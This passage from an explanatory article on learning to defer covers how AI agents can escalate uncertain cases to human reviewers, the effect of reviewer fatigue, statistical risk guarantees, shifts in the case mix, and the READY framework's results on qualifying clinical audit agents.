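where $p$ and $h$ are the agent's and the human's chances of failing on that case. If an error is as bad as four reviews, the form should go to the clerk and the record should not. An agent that escalates the record is not offloading work, since it has judged its own risk correctly. The operator's routing rule is at fault, and a cleaner copy of the record would help more than a second reader.

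*Learning to defer* is the branch of machine learning that trains a system to make this comparison. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Madras and colleagues presented deferral in 2018 as a way to make people and models jointly more accurate and fairer. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag treated the prediction and the choice to defer as a single training problem. The usual training loss counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the cases it defers, and its average is $W$. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) describes abstention as the special case with one expert and a constant penalty for deferring. The simpler rule of escalating whenever $p$ exceeds $b$ comes from this case.

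The training data must include the expert's answers, which can be expensive to collect. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the usual queries to experts, who may be people or larger models.

An evaluator can also check a set of escalations without any training, by calculating how accurate the reviewer must be for the escalations to reduce errors. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) reports a break-even reviewer accuracy of 93.05% in its case study of a system that predicts whether days will be safe. In tests with different levels of reviewer accuracy, deferral began to help between 90% and 95%, as predicted. A reviewer with 90% accuracy would have made that system less accurate, though the reviews might still have been worthwhile if they prevented the most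 serious errors.

A reviewer's mistake may also be final. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on food-aid payments in the United States, where staff review cases that an AI flags as suspicious and may also review unflagged ones. Ordinary review can catch an error that the AI missed, but nobody rechecks a flagged case that a reviewer failed to correct. When reviewers corrected 60% of flagged errors rather than 80%, 24 jurisdictions could reach the target, compared with 25 when the AI instead detected fewer errors.

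### More escalations, more mistakes

Reviewers may also make more mistakes as their queue grows. Agent A from the earlier example would fail 20 of 100 tasks: 8 of the 10 it ranks as riskiest, 7 of the next 20, 3 of the next 30 and 2 of the last 40. The table shows the total errors made by the agent and its reviewers, for three kinds of reviewer. The first is never wrong, and the second is wrong on 8% of cases. The third has an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.2 percentage points for every case in the queue, reaching 8% at 30 escalations and 22% at 100.

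| Tasks escalated | Coverage | Reviewers never wrong | Reviewers wrong 8% of the time | Reviewers who tire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 90% | 12 | 12.8 | 12.4 |
| 30 | 70% | 5 | 7.4 | **7.4** |
| 60 | 40% | 2 | **6.8** | 10.4 |
| 100 | 0% | **0** | 8 | 22 |

The coverage with the fewest errors moves from zero to 40% and then to 70%, although the agent is the same throughout. When reviewers tire, one more escalation adds more errors than their error rate alone would imply. At 30 escalations they are wrong 8% of the time, but another case adds about 0.14 errors: 0.08 on the case itself, and 0.06 because the longer queue makes the reviewers slightly less accurate on the other 30. The agent would fail only 10% of the next tasks it could escalate, so it should keep them.

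The best coverage is even higher when the operator also counts the burden of reviews. If an error is as bad as four reviews and the failures are spread evenly within each group, the operator should escalate 30 tasks to reviewers who are never wrong, but only 20 to reviewers who tire.

In the ultrasound study, doctors made more errors on the scans that the AI was unsure about, though they still did better than the AI on the least certain ones. An operator who measures reviewers' accuracy on a random sample of all cases will therefore probably overestimate their accuracy on escalated cases.

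The evidence on how the number of cases affects reviewers' accuracy is weaker. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when the usual load was 50. One incident can't show how quickly accuracy falls. The paper's main tests use simulated reviewers, whose accuracy rises briefly as they warm up and then falls as they tire. On photographs in 100 categories, their accuracy peaks at 80–100% and falls towards 40–50%, while the classifier's accuracy is 65%.

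Zhang and colleagues trained a policy that accounts for how many cases the reviewer has already handled. It was generally more accurate at each coverage level than four methods that assume a steady reviewer. They also found that sharing the work beat leaving it all to the classifier or the reviewer, but the simulation made this almost inevitable, because a fresh reviewer is better than the classifier and a tired one is worse. The simulated reviewers are also as accurate on hard images as on easy ones, unlike the doctors in the ultrasound study. An operator could get better estimates of reviewer accuracy by inserting cases with known answers into the real queue at different times of day and workloads.

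### Choosing an operating point

Once the whole-system curve is known, an operator can choose a point on it in three ways. Agent A with reviewers who are wrong 8% of the time illustrates each:

- *A risk limit* sets the highest acceptable error rate and escalates as little as possible to meet it. A limit of 8 errors per 100 tasks takes 28 escalations. A limit of 5 is out of reach, because the two together make at least 6.8 errors at any coverage.
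- *A review budget* sets how many cases people can handle. With ten reviews available, the agent escalates its ten riskiest tasks and the total is 12.8 errors.
- *A cost ratio* compares an error with a review. If an error is as bad as four reviews, the agent should escalate tasks with a failure risk above 25% plus the reviewers' 8%, which means the 30 riskiest.

The cost ratio can depend on what the agent predicts. In the study of safe and unsafe days, wrongly predicting that a day was safe was the more harmful mistake, so the system's risk limit was much lower for days it predicted to be safe.

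The same study shows that, with a budget of $k$ reviews, the lowest-cost policy escalates the $k$ cases with the largest expected savings, stopping early if the next review would cost more than it saves. The proof requires that the value of each review not depend on which other cases people review. That condition fails when reviewers tire, because each extra case lowers the value of the other reviews. Using the whole budget may then not be worthwhile, even on the best cases.

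Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer a risk limit because costs are often hard to state, and they give the example of an autopilot disengaging. A risk limit avoids assigning a cost to an error, but it can require a great deal of review for a tiny improvement. An operator who sets one should also check the slope of the curve near the limit.

### A threshold with a guaranteed limit

A threshold that meets a risk limit on past cases may miss it on new ones, partly because the operator picked it for doing well on those past cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, called *selection with guaranteed risk*, allows for this. The operator chooses a limit $r^*$ on selective risk and a small probability $\delta$ of exceeding the bound that the procedure reports. With $m$ labelled cases, the procedure is:

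1. Sort the cases by confidence and start with a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the $n$ cases above the threshold and the $k$ errors among them.
3. Find the upper bound $B$ on the true error rate by solving
$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}B^j(1-B)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m\rceil} .$$
4. If $B$ is below $r^*$, lower the threshold to keep more cases. Otherwise raise it.
5. Halve the search range each time, and report the final threshold with its bound.

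The left side of the equation is the chance of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true rate were $B$. The procedure divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds it tries, because each threshold is another chance to be misled by luck. If confidence ranks the cases badly, the final bound can be far from the limit, so the operator has to check the bound.

A stricter limit on selective risk requires more cases. With 1,000 labelled cases and a $\delta$ of 5%, the procedure tries ten thresholds and allows each a 0.5% chance of error. Even if the agent gets every kept case right, the procedure must keep at least 528 cases to guarantee a selective risk below 1%, or at least 104 to guarantee one below 5%.

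On the CIFAR-10 photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 images to set each threshold and another 5,000 to test it, with a $\delta$ of 0.1%. The measured error stayed within the bound at all six limits from 1% to 6%. The network kept 84.7% of the images at the 2% limit and 96.0% at the 5% limit.

The procedure can't make up for a weak model. *When should we trust the annotation?* applied it to a system that identifies molecules from mass spectra. The right molecule was among the system's top 20 suggestions for 47.6% of spectra. With a limit of 50% on the share of misses, the procedure kept up to 87% of spectra. But the first suggestion was right for only 13% of spectra. When only the first suggestion counted, the procedure could guarantee a limit for just a small part of the data.

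The guarantee covers only the cases that the agent keeps, so it does not account for reviewers' mistakes. To bound the whole system's error at a fixed threshold, an evaluator can apply the same kind of bound to final outcomes on fresh cases, counting every wrong result as an error, whether the agent or a reviewer produced it.

### When the case mix changes

The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same population as the labelled ones. Suppose the agent fails on 1% of the routine cases it keeps and 10% of the complex ones. If nine in ten kept cases are routine, its selective risk is 1.9%, and a large enough sample could guarantee that it stays below 3%. If the routine share falls to six in ten, selective risk rises to 4.6%, even though the agent is no worse at either kind of case.

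If the agent is less confident about complex cases, a fixed threshold also sends more work to reviewers when the mix of cases gets harder. The extra cases are likely to be difficult for people too, and reviewers have less time for each. Whole-system error can then rise through both the agent's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the reviewers' mistakes on the cases it escalates.

In the ultrasound study, the best coverage shifted towards more human involvement when the scans came from new hospitals or devices. Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not suit new data, and they advise collecting new data to reset it. The ranking of cases by uncertainty may transfer better than the threshold. When Maganti applied the retina system to two other image collections without retraining, its accuracy, measured by overlap with the true vessels, fell by 6.5 points, but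 the AUROC for finding errors from its uncertainty stayed above 0.83. If the ranking is still good, resetting the threshold may be enough.

*Careful Judge* (2026) describes a system that uses each human answer both to correct the AI and to reset its escalation threshold as the AI changes. Answers on escalated cases alone would not reveal a rise in errors among the cases the AI keeps, so an operator should also send a random sample of those cases for review.

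### How READY qualifies an agent

READY, the framework that Chatrath and colleagues published in September 2026, limits the combined risk of the agent and reviewers. It defines reliability as the share of all cases that end correctly, $1 - W$, and selects the lowest-cost threshold that meets a reliability target. When every review costs the same, this is the threshold with the highest coverage among those that meet the target.

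The clinical audits split the 750 cases into two halves. On the first half, they calculated reliability at every available confidence threshold from each agent's selective risk, assuming that clinicians resolve 90% of escalated cases correctly. They then chose the threshold with the highest coverage at which reliability beat the target by 5 percentage points, and applied it unchanged to the second half. An agent qualified only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for reliability reached the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of the policies tried qualified with the 5-point margin, but only 46% did without it.

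At a target of 76%, 15 of the 16 agents qualified. The table's last column gives the lowest clinician success rate at which each agent would still qualify with the same threshold.

| Agent | Cases reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Clinician success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
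| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | none |

GLM-5.2 needed the least review, and its estimate was just above the target, but its lower bound was below it. Even perfect clinicians would not have made it qualify at that threshold, because they would have reviewed only about one case in nine. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated only five levels of confidence, and no threshold short of full review met the target on the first half. It qualified only because clinicians would review every case, and Chatrath and colleagues don't count that as a deployment.

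An accuracy target of 76% still allows 24 wrong audits in 100. At a target of 85%, every agent needed clinicians to review more than 90% of its cases. No agent could have met a target above 90%, because its accuracy on the cases it kept never exceeded the clinicians' assumed success rate.

The 90% success rate for clinicians is the weakest part of the result because nobody measured it. If clinicians resolved 80% of escalated cases correctly and the thresholds stayed the same, 12 agents would qualify instead of 15. At 75%, only five would. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers' success may vary with the threshold, since a more selective policy may send them harder cases, and they call for future evaluations to measure it directly. A hospital that measured its reviewers' success could recalculate the results from the saved runs. If its mix of patients or the agent changed, it would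 have to run the agent again and repeat the whole qualification.
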